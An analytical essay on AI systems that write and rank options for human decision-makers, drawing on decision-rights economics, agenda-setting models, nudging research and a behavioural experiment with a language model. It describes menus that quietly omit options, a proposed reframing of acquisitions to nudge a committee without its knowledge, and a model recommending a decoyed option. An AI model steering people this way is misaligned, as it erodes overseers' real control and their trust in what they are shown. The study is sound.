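# Intelligent choice architectures and human decision rights when AI agents present the options

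## Decision rights, choice architecture and the power of whoever writes the options

An intelligent choice architecture is an AI system that generates options for a decision, ranks and explains them, and leaves the final choice to a person. The management researchers David Kiron and Michael Schrage described the idea in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* defines it as a combination of generative AI, which writes new material, and predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes. The menu is the set of options that reaches the person.

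Suppose a manager who has to cut her company's delivery costs asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for proposals. The agent searches the shipping records and returns three plans: close a depot, renegotiate with the main carrier, or send fewer and larger deliveries. Each comes with a forecast saving and a paragraph of reasons. She picks the second, and the agent sends the letters. On the organisation chart, she made the decision. But she never saw the plans that the agent generated and dropped, so she cannot tell whether one of them would have suited her better. Who decided depends on which part of the decision one means, and economists were separating decisions into parts in this way long before a program could draft a plan.

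### The right to decide and the steps of a decision

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Inside a company, this is a person's or group's formal authority and responsibility to make a given kind of decision. A manager holds the decision right over carrier contracts because the company will honour what she agrees. Unlike the owner of a truck, she cannot sell what she holds and keep the money. For Jensen and Meckling, this is the main difference between firms and markets. In a market, sales tend to move rights to the people who can use them best, whereas a firm has to assign rights deliberately, then measure and reward performance so that the holders use them well.

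Knowledge makes decision rights hard to assign. Decisions improve when the person with the right also has the relevant knowledge, and a firm can bring the two together by moving either one. An intelligent choice architecture leaves the right where it was and tries to move the knowledge. By Jensen and Meckling's demanding standard, knowledge has moved only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book is not enough. The paragraph of reasons under each plan may not be enough either. If the manager cannot see why the carrier should be expected to give way, the manager has the right to decide but the knowledge is still in the software.

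Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the decision process into four steps.

| Step | What it consists of | In the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals for the use of resources and the structure of contracts | The AI agent drafts three plans |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals to implement | The manager picks one |
| Implementation | Carrying out the chosen proposal | The AI agent sends the letters |
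| Monitoring | Measuring the performance of those who decide, and rewarding them accordingly | The manager checks the savings at the end of the year |

"Separation of Ownership and Control", by Fama and Jensen, divides decisions into four steps. Initiation and implementation make up decision management, while ratification and monitoring make up decision control. Fama and Jensen argue that organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences, such as large corporations and charities, survive partly because they give management and control of the same decision to different people. A shopkeeper who knows everything relevant and stands to lose her own money can safely do all four steps herself.

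An AI agent bears none of the losses from a bad plan, so by this reasoning somebody else should control what it proposes. The usual device is an approval gate, a point at which the system must stop until a person accepts or rejects its proposal. With a gate, a person still ratifies decisions, but the software initiates them. "Human in the loop" is a looser term for any arrangement in which a person must take part before an automated decision takes effect. It doesn't specify which step the person takes part in, so it covers both someone who sets the goals and writes half the options and someone who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day.

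Fama and Jensen add that in a complex organisation the knowledge needed for control, like the knowledge needed for management, is spread among many people. Control therefore has to go to people who know the subject of the decision, and seniority alone does not qualify someone to staff an approval gate.

### How a menu steers the person who chooses from it

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term choice architecture in 2008 for the way someone selects, orders and frames options, and sets defaults, before another person chooses. Many features of the environment in which people decide can influence them, whether or not they notice, and *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) calls whoever creates that environment a choice architect. A doctor who describes two treatments to a patient is a choice architect, and so is the designer of a pension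 form.

Whoever writes the options cannot avoid influencing the choice. Johnson, Shu and colleagues (2012) point out in *Beyond nudges* that every presentation has some order and some default, even if the default is only that nothing changes, and that people pick an option more often when it is the default. They divide the choice architect's tools into those for deciding what to present, including how many options to show, and those for deciding how to present it. More options raise the chance that one of them fits, but also take more effort to compare. As a starting point, they suggest four or five options, none of them worse than another on every count, with more available on request.

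Some of their examples come close to an AI-written menu. Product recommendation systems can help shoppers find a better match with less searching. They can also change what people buy through the products displayed next to the recommended one or the features the screen makes prominent. People facing a long list tend to narrow it down on one or two features before comparing the remaining options carefully, so a display that makes one feature easy to compare favours options that do well on it. Each of the manager's three plans has a forecast saving at the top, so she will probably compare savings first, and a plan with a modest saving and little risk of a strike starts at a disadvantage.

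Johnson and colleagues also suggest setting the default to whatever most people pick when they must choose actively, with no default and no time pressure. A company could apply the same test to its AI's recommendations by showing some managers the plans without a recommendation and comparing their choices with those of managers who saw one.

The test can detect a slanted presentation of the plans on the list, but not the omission of other plans. Omission matters a good deal when the architect also invents the options. It mattered less when the architect was arranging dishes in a canteen or funds in a pension scheme, where the full range was more or less known.

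### From a full list to a single proposal

Engineers met the problem in the 1970s, in the remote control of machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how human operators and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is the origin of a scale of automation that people usually quote in a ten-rung version published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. At the bottom the computer gives no help, and at the top it acts alone and ignores the human. Five of the rungs in between concern options and approval:

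- The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
- The computer narrows the set to a few.
- The computer suggests one.
- The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

A person keeps some formal say on every one of these rungs. Moving up the first three removes more of the alternatives before the person sees them. The step from approval to veto instead changes what happens when an inattentive supervisor doesn't respond. The action stops under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule.

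The scale fits an AI agent imperfectly. It combines how far the computer narrows the options with how far it acts on them, but a system can narrow the options a great deal without acting on any. Parasuraman and his co-authors dealt with this by separating automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. Another problem is that the lowest of the five rungs, where the computer offers a "complete set" of options, is impossible for open-ended problems. A computer might list all the sensible moves for a mechanical arm on the seabed, but nobody can list every way to cut delivery costs, so any list a computer offers for that problem is already a selection.

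Most research on people working with AI has studied decisions in which the AI did not write the options. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed experiments on the subject in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, and describe the common arrangement as one in which the AI supplies a prediction or recommendation that the person may follow or ignore. Typical tasks ask whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a patient has a disease, or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, so the possible answers are set before the AI produces anything. Researchers can learn a lot from such experiments about ratification, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. They can learn much less about decisions in which the machine has also drawn up the answers.

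### Formal and real authority

The word "enough" in that definition raises a problem, because checking takes time and a sensible person will not check everything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how much a boss will check and how that affects her control. It distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. The paper claims that real authority depends on who has the information.

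In the model a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one is bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss investigates and learns the value of every project with probability E; with probability 1 − E she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the values with probability e. The boss has formal authority and can overrule any proposal. Three things can then happen:

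- With probability E the boss is informed. She picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate has proposed.
- With probability (1 − E)e only the subordinate is informed. He proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is worth more to her than nothing and she has no better idea.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) neither is informed, and nothing goes ahead.

The subordinate has real authority in the second case. If he is well informed, with e at 0.9, and the boss informs herself half the time, so that E is 0.5, his proposal settles the matter with probability (1 − E)e = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If she becomes busy and E drops to 0.1, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though her formal rights have not changed.

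Whether she should mind losing control depends on how well his favourite project serves her. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a congruence parameter, α. If her own favourite project would bring her a profit of B, his brings her αB on average. Before the cost of checking, her expected profit is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB. If B is 100, e stays at 0.9 and α is 0.8, the drop in E from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts her expected profit from 86 to about 75, and the hours she saves may well be worth the difference. If α is 0.3, the same drop in E cuts it from 63.5 to about 34, a severe loss. She may not be able to tell which case she is in.

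In the model, she also checks less when her subordinate is better informed, because checking is then less worthwhile. She investigates until the effort of a little more certainty outweighs its value, which is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, that value is 60 when he is informed half the time and 28 when he is informed nine times in ten. A manager who signs more and reads less as her software improves may therefore be behaving rationally. She shows automation bias when she checks less than this calculation would justify, for example because fluent explanations have led her to overestimate α.

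Overload and urgency push E down further. A boss with many subordinates has to divide a fixed amount of attention among them. A boss who can start investigating only once the proposal arrives will stop sooner if delay is harmful, and she will approve the proposal without looking if she expects it to suit her well enough. Software that drafts a plan in minutes can create both overload and urgency, since it multiplies the proposals waiting for a signature and makes the signature the slowest part of the process.

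An uninformed boss can sometimes still protect herself, as Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote. If some of the projects that tempt the subordinate would cause her an actual loss, and he can produce evidence that she can verify without effort, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled those projects out. This condition gives an approval gate some force even when the approver has done no research of her own. It works only with what they call hard information. A clause in the existing carrier contract is hard information because the manager can read it, but a forecast that the carrier will concede six per cent is soft, even if a long argument supports it.

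They acknowledge that real authority is difficult to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates misses the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Any approval rate for an AI system is similarly hard to interpret. A rate close to 100 per cent could mean that the system's proposals are good or that the person approving them has stopped reading them.

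### What control of the menu is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss loses control because she does not know enough. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, describe how a decision-maker can lose control even when everyone has full information. In their example of local referendums, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget goes to a fall-back level already set by law. The official, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, wants the largest budget the voters will pass.

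A version with a single approver shows the mechanism. Let the budget be a number, and let each side's loss be the distance between the outcome and its own ideal. The status quo is 0, the approver's ideal is 4 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Rejecting a proposal leaves the approver at 0, a distance of 4 from what she wants. She will therefore accept anything no more than 4 away from her ideal, which means anything up to 8. The proposer knows this and offers 8. She accepts, and her loss is 4, exactly what it would have been had nobody proposed anything. The proposer has moved from a loss of 10 to a loss of 2. (At 8 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Otherwise the proposer offers a shade less.)

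She has a real veto and uses it intelligently, but gains nothing from it. A longer menu doesn't help either if the same party writes every option. Offered 8, 9 and 10, she compares the three, correctly picks 8 and ends up in the same place, perhaps with a stronger sense of having chosen.

Other changes do help. The most direct is to give the approver the right to add an option, so that she can write in 4, choose it and reduce her loss to zero. Competition also helps. Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to "barriers to entry" in the formulation of alternatives, and a rival who only wanted its own plan adopted could beat 8 with 7, then face a bid of 6, and so on until the offers reached 4. A better fall-back also shifts the result. If the status quo were 2 instead of 0, the approver would refuse anything above 6, so she would get 6 instead of 8. This leads to a finding that Romer and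 Rosenthal call seemingly perverse: voters can be better off if the official may levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then no longer means closing the schools. The manager's equivalent is to prepare a tolerable plan of her own before she opens the agent's three options.

The right to add an option helps an approver only to the extent that she knows what else is possible. She knows that 4 is possible in Romer and Rosenthal's model, but in Aghion and Tirole's she may not, and then she has nothing to write on the blank line at the bottom of the menu. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999) also found that people and a computer generating options jointly did significantly worse than either did alone. That experiment measured how well operators performed a control task and involved no conflict over goals,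 so it does not test the argument that an approver's own option protects her interests. It does suggest that adding her own option can make the work slower or worse, and that she might do better to write it before seeing the machine's.

Repeated proposals give the setter even more power over a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals to a legislature, adapting each to what earlier votes have put in place. Although the voters are sophisticated and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, the setter gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. This result requires the voters' preferences to meet a condition that holds in many settings with a rich range of policies. A single approver with steady preferences is safer because she can refuse any step that would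 leave her worse off. A committee lacks that protection because a different majority can approve each step. A board that approves an AI agent's plans one after another is therefore more exposed in this respect than a single manager.

### A menu can lean without anyone wanting it to

The superintendent wants a bigger budget, and Aghion and Tirole's subordinate wants the project that is best for his career. An AI agent's menu can be biased even if the agent has no interests of its own. The shipping records may include prices but not drivers' complaints, so plans whose benefits show up in prices rank highest. The ranking may use first-year savings and place a plan that pays off in the third year near the bottom. Or the model may have learned from many business documents in which renegotiating with the supplier is the standard answer. Experts who choose between options that an AI agent argues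 for can end up following such a bias.

Only part of Aghion and Tirole's model still applies when the subordinate is an AI agent. The boss's side does, because it needs only α, the share of her possible profit that the proposal delivers, and it makes no difference to her whether α is low because of ambition or because of a gap in the data. The subordinate's side applies less well. In the model he works harder when he expects to be overruled less, so a boss who neglects her checking gets more effort from him. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best-run firm always keeps its bosses somewhat overloaded. A program has no such reason to slacken when a manager checks its plans closely. If its effort does not depend on her attention, she gains nothing by neglecting her checking, and the case for checking an AI agent is stronger than the case for checking an equally good employee.

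Romer and Rosenthal's result depends more heavily on motive. To offer 8, a proposer must know the most the approver will accept and propose exactly that. A merely lopsided system might offer 6 one day and 3 the next, and either would leave her better off than the status quo. The offer of 8 is better read as a worst case than as a forecast. Still, pressure towards higher offers can come from outside the software. A vendor that earns more when its customers spend more, and keeps adjusting its product towards the proposals that bring in the most approved spending, could get close to 8 by trial and error, without any intention in the program.

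The remedies also differ. A firm can pay an employee enough for good results that he recommends what the boss would have chosen, which is one of Aghion and Tirole's solutions. Bonuses don't work on a ranking rule, so the firm has to change the rule, which requires someone to first look at the plans the system left out.

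## The MIT Sloan Management Review programme on intelligent choice architectures

Since 2024, David Kiron and Michael Schrage have been writing about who should be responsible for that ranking rule and what the job involves. Kiron is the editorial director for research at *MIT Sloan Management Review*, and Schrage is a research fellow at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large technology-services company, sponsored their research and collaborated on it.

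The series began in October 2024 with *Intelligent Choices Reshape Decision-Making and Productivity*, in which Kiron and Schrage (2024) argued that executives need better choices before they can make better decisions. They adopted Thaler and Sunstein's idea of choice architecture and proposed that AI design the choices. They also asked, but did not answer, when a person may disregard a machine's options. In December, *Intelligent Choice Architectures in the Retail and Consumer Packaged Goods Sectors* (Schrage and Kiron, 2024) added examples from shops and drinks companies. *The Great Power Shift* (Schrage and Kiron, 2025) made decision rights the main subject in January, and *Winning With Intelligent Choice Architectures* (Schrage and Kiron, 2025) drew the material together in a longer report in July. In August 2026, Schrage published a working paper of his own, which expresses much more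 concern about delegation than anything in the series.

### How the system makes a menu and then changes it

Schrage and Kiron define an intelligent choice architecture as a system that generates options and forecasts their results. It also learns from outcomes, looks for more information and, by design, changes which choices reach the person who decides.

One of their examples contains most of the parts. A large beverage company, which Schrage and Kiron do not name, built a system that offers its sales leaders several pricing and promotion options, each with projected sales, volume and profit. Once a leader has picked one, the system drafts the message to the retailer. With invented figures, a full round could run like this:

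1. The generative model drafts three options for the summer: hold the price, cut it by 5 per cent, or sell two drinks as a bundle.
2. The predictive model, which has learned from past sales, forecasts volume and profit for each.
3. The system sets out the trade-offs. The price cut sells 12 per cent more bottles but earns 3 per cent less. The bundle sells 4 per cent more and earns 2 per cent more, but needs shelf space that the retailer may refuse.
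4. The sales leader picks the bundle.
5. At the end of the summer the system compares actual sales with its forecast and adjusts its model.
6. The autumn menu has two kinds of bundle on it and no price cut.

To make the fifth step possible, Schrage and Kiron advise companies to record the options they considered, what they chose and why, and what improvement followed. They also suggest a "3x3 rule", under which every significant decision needs three viable options and three measures of the outcome.

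The feedback is incomplete because sales figures show what the bundle earned but not what the untried price cut would have earned. Unless the system sometimes presents neglected options again, or the company runs a trial, an early preference can become permanent. Mark O'Flaherty, who runs digital data and AI at the telecoms company BT, told Schrage and Kiron that unless companies define how AI learns from their decisions, it will "keep reinforcing the wrong ones".

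An intelligent choice architecture can create new options and explain what a person would give up by taking them, whereas a conventional recommender, such as the one on a streaming service, ranks items that already exist. It also keeps adjusting the options to the person and to the results, unlike a fixed nudge such as a default pension contribution rate, which stays as its designer set it. In supermarkets, the old nudge is to put a preferred product at eye level. In the version that Schrage and Kiron describe, the system would weigh expected demand, how easily shoppers can reach the shelf, and how much each manufacturer will pay for the spot, and would then learn from what sells. Shoppers would have no way of knowing how much the manufacturers' payments affected the placement.

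Schrage and Kiron apply the label "intelligent choice architecture" more loosely than they define it. They include Mastercard's fraud detection, which spots suspicious patterns in card payments, although their account doesn't describe anyone choosing from a menu. They also include Walmart's training system, which shows staff lessons on price changes in the morning and on depositing cash in the afternoon, and which sounds much like a recommender. Evidence that these systems work well doesn't show whether AI that writes options does too.

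### Decision Rights 2.0

Most companies treat decision rights as a chart that managers draw up once. Schrage and Kiron want rules for how authority moves between people and software while the work is going on, and call the result Decision Rights 2.0. The July report lists three kinds of rule:

- *Intervention privileges* determine when a person may override an agent.
- *Escalation paths* determine when an agent must pass a decision up.
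- *Consensus protocols* determine how people and machines reach a decision jointly.

They pose these as questions for each company to answer. A company might decide that the manager with the carrier contracts can stop any letter before the agent sends it, that the agent must ask her about contracts above £100,000, and that a colleague steps in when her estimate of the savings differs from the agent's by more than a fifth.

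All of these rules apply once a proposal exists. Meta decision rights, the rights to design the system that produces the options, apply earlier. Schrage and Kiron illustrate them with an imagined logistics company whose AI plans routes to minimise fuel use. The company saves money and cuts its emissions, but high-value deliveries lose priority without anyone having decided they should.

In a made-up example, one route burns 90 litres of fuel and reaches an important customer at four in the afternoon, while another burns 100 litres and arrives at nine in the morning. A router that counts only fuel ranks the afternoon route higher. If it shows the planner only the best three of several hundred routes, the morning one may not appear. If someone adds a penalty of 15 litres for reaching an important customer late, the afternoon route scores 105 and ranks below the morning route, which scores 100.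 Any penalty above 10 litres would reverse the order. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much the customer matters, for every planner and every day, and the planner who picks from the list may not know that the penalty exists.

Schrage and Kiron say that companies which ignore meta decision rights will find their systems "quietly becoming de facto policy makers". This point is sound, since it follows from how any ranking works and doesn't depend on their interviews. Their argument about accountability is less convincing. Many companies use a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In their first article Kiron and Schrage imagined an AI version that would adjust decision rights "fluidly" as a project changed, and by July 2025 they wanted accountability itself to become fluid. But Jensen and Meckling say that a firm must measure and reward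 the people who hold decision rights, and to do that it has to know who held them when a decision was made. If those rights move with a software estimate of who is best placed to decide, a manager could have to answer for a decision she did not know was hers.

Ordinary performance indicators measure outputs such as sales, so Schrage and Kiron propose five others that measure the quality of the set of options and of the system that presents it.

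| Proposed measure | Question it should answer |
|---|---|
| Framing agility | How quickly and well does the system change the options when circumstances change? |
| Option innovation rate | What share of decisions include a high-value alternative that nobody had considered before? |
| Feedback loop integration speed | How fast do results improve later menus? |
| Intelligence activation latency | How quickly does the system bring in the right people and AI? |
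| Governance transparency index | Can people explain, understand or audit the logic that frames and filters the options? |

The programme gives no formulas for its metrics. The option innovation rate could be calculated as the share of a manager's decisions that included a good option that was new to her, so 10 such decisions out of 40 in a quarter would give a rate of 25 per cent. But somebody would have to judge which options were good, including those she turned down, and a supplier could raise the score by padding menus with novelties. The governance transparency index comes closest to addressing the problem of omitted plans, but to be useful it would need a definite test, such as the share of past menus for which an auditor can recover the discarded options and find out why the system dropped them.

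### Liberty Mutual, Sanofi and Danaher

Liberty Mutual, an American insurer, is one example of how far companies had put these ideas into practice by mid-2025. It built an agent on 20,000 internal knowledge articles to train new claims adjusters and help them sort incoming calls. Monica Caldas, its global chief information officer, told Schrage and Kiron that the company had saved more than 200,000 person-hours. That figure measures labour, not the quality of settlements. By July, Schrage and Kiron described adjusters exploring alternative scenarios informed by past outcomes and models of negotiation, which is much closer to their definition of an intelligent choice architecture. Caldas also speaks more plainly about control than the other interviewees, saying "There's always a human in the loop, but the loop is getting tighter."

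The French drug maker Sanofi uses AI to help decide which research projects to fund. Drug companies often persist with a weak candidate because they have already spent so much on it (sunk-cost bias), and Sanofi wants its system to help leaders move the money elsewhere. Emmanuel Frenehard, Sanofi's chief digital officer, says the company's first reason for deploying AI is to reduce human bias. Schrage and Kiron do not say how many projects Sanofi stopped, or what its leaders would have done without the system. A system that makes people quicker to abandon projects could also lead them to drop some that would have recovered, and nobody would know which drugs Sanofi had failed to develop as a result.

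Danaher, a biotechnology company, was only starting to deploy its system when Schrage and Kiron wrote about it. The company plans to use "cockpits" that condense complex data for decisions about acquisitions, product strategy and innovation. Martin Stumpe, its chief data and AI officer, says leaders will be able to immediately explore data that analysts would have needed weeks to prepare. Leaders keep the authority to decide, but Schrage and Kiron observe that people who rely on such a cockpit often can't see its thresholds and priorities. If it screened out every acquisition target with sales below some figure, executives would choose among the larger ones and might not know that the others had been excluded.

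### The forecasting agent and the learning-authority dilemma

Schrage and Kiron describe an unnamed pharmaceutical company where an AI agent went from helping finance managers with revenue projections to setting them itself. The agent generated alternative forecasts, which the managers could at first take or leave. As the model improved, the managers and the agent produced the most accurate forecasts by working together, an example of complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Eventually the agent was more accurate without the managers' intervention, and it gained the authority to set the projections and revise them as new information arrived.

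Schrage and Kiron's one-paragraph account does not give the size of the errors at any stage, the number of forecasts or the time the change took, so readers cannot tell whether the managers' contribution had become clearly harmful or only slightly so. Still, the company may well have been right to make the change. Revenue comes in every quarter, so the company could keep running scores for managers alone, the agent alone and both together, and transfer the decision right when the scores justified it. An acquisition cannot be scored this way because it happens once, its results take years to appear, and the directors may disagree about what it was for.

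Schrage and Kiron derive the "learning-authority dilemma" from cases like this. In January 2025 they described it as the conflict that arises when a system's ability to decide exceeds its formal decision rights. The company then either forgoes better decisions or hands over authority. They recommend testing the system regularly and deliberately expanding its authority when the results justify it, while keeping oversight in place.

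By July, with Danaher as the example, the dilemma had become that managers still own their decisions but make them in an environment that has "quietly evolved to prefer certain kinds of outcomes". At the drug company, the agent's formal authority lagged behind its ability until somebody decided to raise it, whereas at Danaher the agent's real authority could grow without any change in its formal authority. Testing the system and giving it more authority when it does well would address the drug company's problem but do little for Danaher's, because every forecast in a cockpit can be accurate even if the cockpit leaves out the targets its owners would have preferred.

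### Does a stronger choice architect empower the person who chooses?

Schrage and Kiron claim that the more power a company gives to AI choice architects, the more empowered its human decision makers can become. They argue that when software finds and arranges the options, people have more attention left for judgment, see more alternatives and better understand the trade-offs. Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, repeated the claim almost word for word in *Why businesses need Intelligent Choice Architectures to make AI a success*, a piece for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026.

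The argument has some merit, since a manager who would have thought of two plans on her own can do more when she sees four with honest forecasts. But the claim is about power, and other parts of the series locate that power elsewhere. *The Great Power Shift* predicts that the power to shape decision environments will supersede the power to make individual decisions. This helps a manager only if she also does the shaping. Ben Peterson, a vice president at Walmart, told Schrage and Kiron that the systems companies build, rather than senior leaders, now make the most strategic decisions in retail. Schrage and Kiron look forward to environments where better choices become "algorithmically and operationally inevitable", which leaves the chooser with little to do.

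In a more troubling example from the first article, Kiron and Schrage suggest that a system could counteract an executive committee's aversion to risk by presenting acquisitions as "growth opportunities" instead of "financial risks", "subtly encouraging bolder decisions". Somebody must first have concluded that the committee is too cautious. If the committee is asked and agrees, the system is helping it to do what it wants. If nobody asks, the members lose some control over how much risk the company takes, through a change of wording that they are unlikely to notice.

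The interviews cannot settle the matter. Schrage and Kiron spoke to almost two dozen executives over a year, all of whom stressed that their organisations were at an early stage. The fifteen whom the July report thanks by name are nearly all chief information officers, heads of AI and other senior people who buy, build or oversee such systems. None is a claims adjuster or store manager who receives the menus. TCS, the sponsor, sells AI services, and a TCS vice president appears among the contributors to two of the articles. The accounts may still be accurate, but *The Great Power Shift* also asserts that organisations using AI to generate sets of choices achieve superior outcomes. Testing that claim requires a comparison with similar organisations, or similar decisions, without the AI, and the series contains no such control group. In the one pilot for which it reports a before-and-after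 comparison, a bank used a language model to summarise meetings, not to generate options, and participants were much more satisfied with their meetings than staff had been in earlier surveys.

In the December 2024 article, Schrage and Kiron advised retailers to run fortnightly experiments comparing the results of ordinary decisions with those of decisions made from AI-written options. This is the right test, but they have not published any such experiments.

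### How far does arranging the options move people?

Both the hope and the worry assume that the way a menu is arranged makes a real difference to what people pick. Researchers on nudging have argued for years about how much. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = 0.45) between groups with and without a nudge, which they later corrected to 0.43. At 0.43, a typical person in the nudged group would score higher than about 67 per cent of the other group. Changes to the structure of the options, such as defaults, consistently had larger effects than changes to their description.

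However, journals prefer positive results, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined models of how likely a result is to be published with models of how effects shrink as studies become more precise, and gave most weight to the models that best predicted the data. The average fell to 0.04, which means the typical nudged person would score higher than about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged. For structural changes, the kind that matters most for a menu, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range of zero to 0.43. In finance, they found strong evidence against an average effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also rejected the optimistic reading,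 with a corrected average of 0.01.

An average near zero could mean that nudges do nothing, or that some work and others backfire. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues for the second reading. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many negative effects that nobody published. The true distribution might instead be lopsided, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones. Replication Index estimates a mean of 0.37, with a wide margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60, using only the positive results and a method that doesn't assume a bell curve.

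This is a fair criticism of the headline "no evidence", but 0.37 is no substitute for the original 0.43. It is the average size of a nudge's effect given that the effect goes in the intended direction, and a company installing a new menu doesn't know in advance that it will. Effects also vary too widely within a single category for an average to help anyone design a menu. In one food study cited by Data Colada, a blog on research methods, 750 people imagined a restaurant meal with a friend and the nudge backfired (d = −0.24). In another, diners who received larger portions ate more (d = 3.08), although Replication Index shows that a quirk of measurement inflated that figure and that about 0.8 is more plausible.

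Later syntheses have not ended the dispute. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues that combined fourteen meta-analyses with about 30 million participants. Its pooled effect was 0.27, but this fell almost to zero after a correction for small studies, though that correction may be too strong. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered financial incentives and training as well as nudges, and its estimate fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after adjusting for publication bias. Perhaps the most useful comparison for a company comes from the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the complete records of two organisations that run nudge trials for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that those 126 trials raised take-up by an average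 of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials published in academic journals.

So a company should expect modest effects from order and wording alone, with a chance of much larger effects in either direction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also cites evidence that nudges work better when they favour an option the person already wanted, and that disclosing them makes no difference. If this holds for executives, relabelling the acquisitions would sway a committee half-inclined to buy but have little effect on one that was opposed.

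These studies apply only in part to menus written by AI, because a nudge, by definition, leaves every option available. When a system drops the morning delivery route before the planner sees the list, the planner's chance of picking that route falls to zero, whatever the true value of d.

### An experiment with advice from a language model

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's nudge unit, has tested more directly whether AI can help people overcome their biases, as Sanofi hopes. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes BIT's online experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants worked through short scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult a large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before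 answering. A fourth also had to use the model, but BIT had instructed it to ask reflective questions and withhold answers.

In the sunk-cost scenario, a club had booked a hotel room for its meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. Half the participants read that the club had made a nonrefundable payment of $300 or £300 to the hotel, and the other half read that it had paid $30 or £30. The larger payment raised the share who stuck with the hotel by 29 percentage points without AI, and by 16 points among those who had to consult the ordinary model. The model also reduced outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants imagined that they were taxi drivers and had taken a passenger to the airport by the more reliable of two routes. Those who read that the passenger had missed the flight were more likely to switch to the less reliable route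 for the next trip than those who read that the trip went well, by 32 points without AI and 10 with the model. When participants guessed the number of daily births in the United States after seeing a random figure of either 100 or 50,000, the larger figure moved the median guess by about 24,000 without AI and about 2,000 with it.

In the scenario closest to menu design, the AI's advice instead strengthened the menu's influence. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, print alone for the same high price, which was there only to make the full package look like a bargain. Adding the decoy cut the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points among people without AI, and by about 30 among those who had to consult the model. In BIT's own tests, the model sometimes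 correctly identified the decoy and its effect on people's choices, then recommended the full package as the logical choice. The other three scenarios had a right answer, or at least a fact to ignore, whereas this choice depended on what the person wanted and on who had added the third option.

BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone new versions of the sunk-cost and decoy problems. The groups no longer differed significantly, so the experiment did not support Schrage and Kiron's claim that better choices "make better decision makers". But a few minutes of online scenarios is a weak test of learning, and people who use such a system for a year might learn more or lose more skill.

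Uneven drop-out is another reason to treat the results with caution. Waiting for the model was tedious, and only 70 per cent of those who had to consult the ordinary model and 65 per cent of those with the reflective one finished, compared with 94 per cent of the group without AI. Those who finished were younger and better off than those who gave up. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the drop-outs, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse. The experiment also tested advice on options that BIT had written. Controlled evidence on menus that an AI has narrowed comes from other experiments, including one with a simulated wildfire.

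### Schrage on what delegation does to the person

Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, opens with a chief financial officer who clears seventeen agent-written recommendations after midnight, nearly all with "approve". Schrage asks which version of the officer approved them, the one who set the priorities for the quarter or the one who wanted an empty queue. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. Schrage writes that there is no neutral default. An agent that obeys its latest instruction serves whichever self is typing, so it can be perfectly loyal and still help the tired officer undo what the rested one decided.

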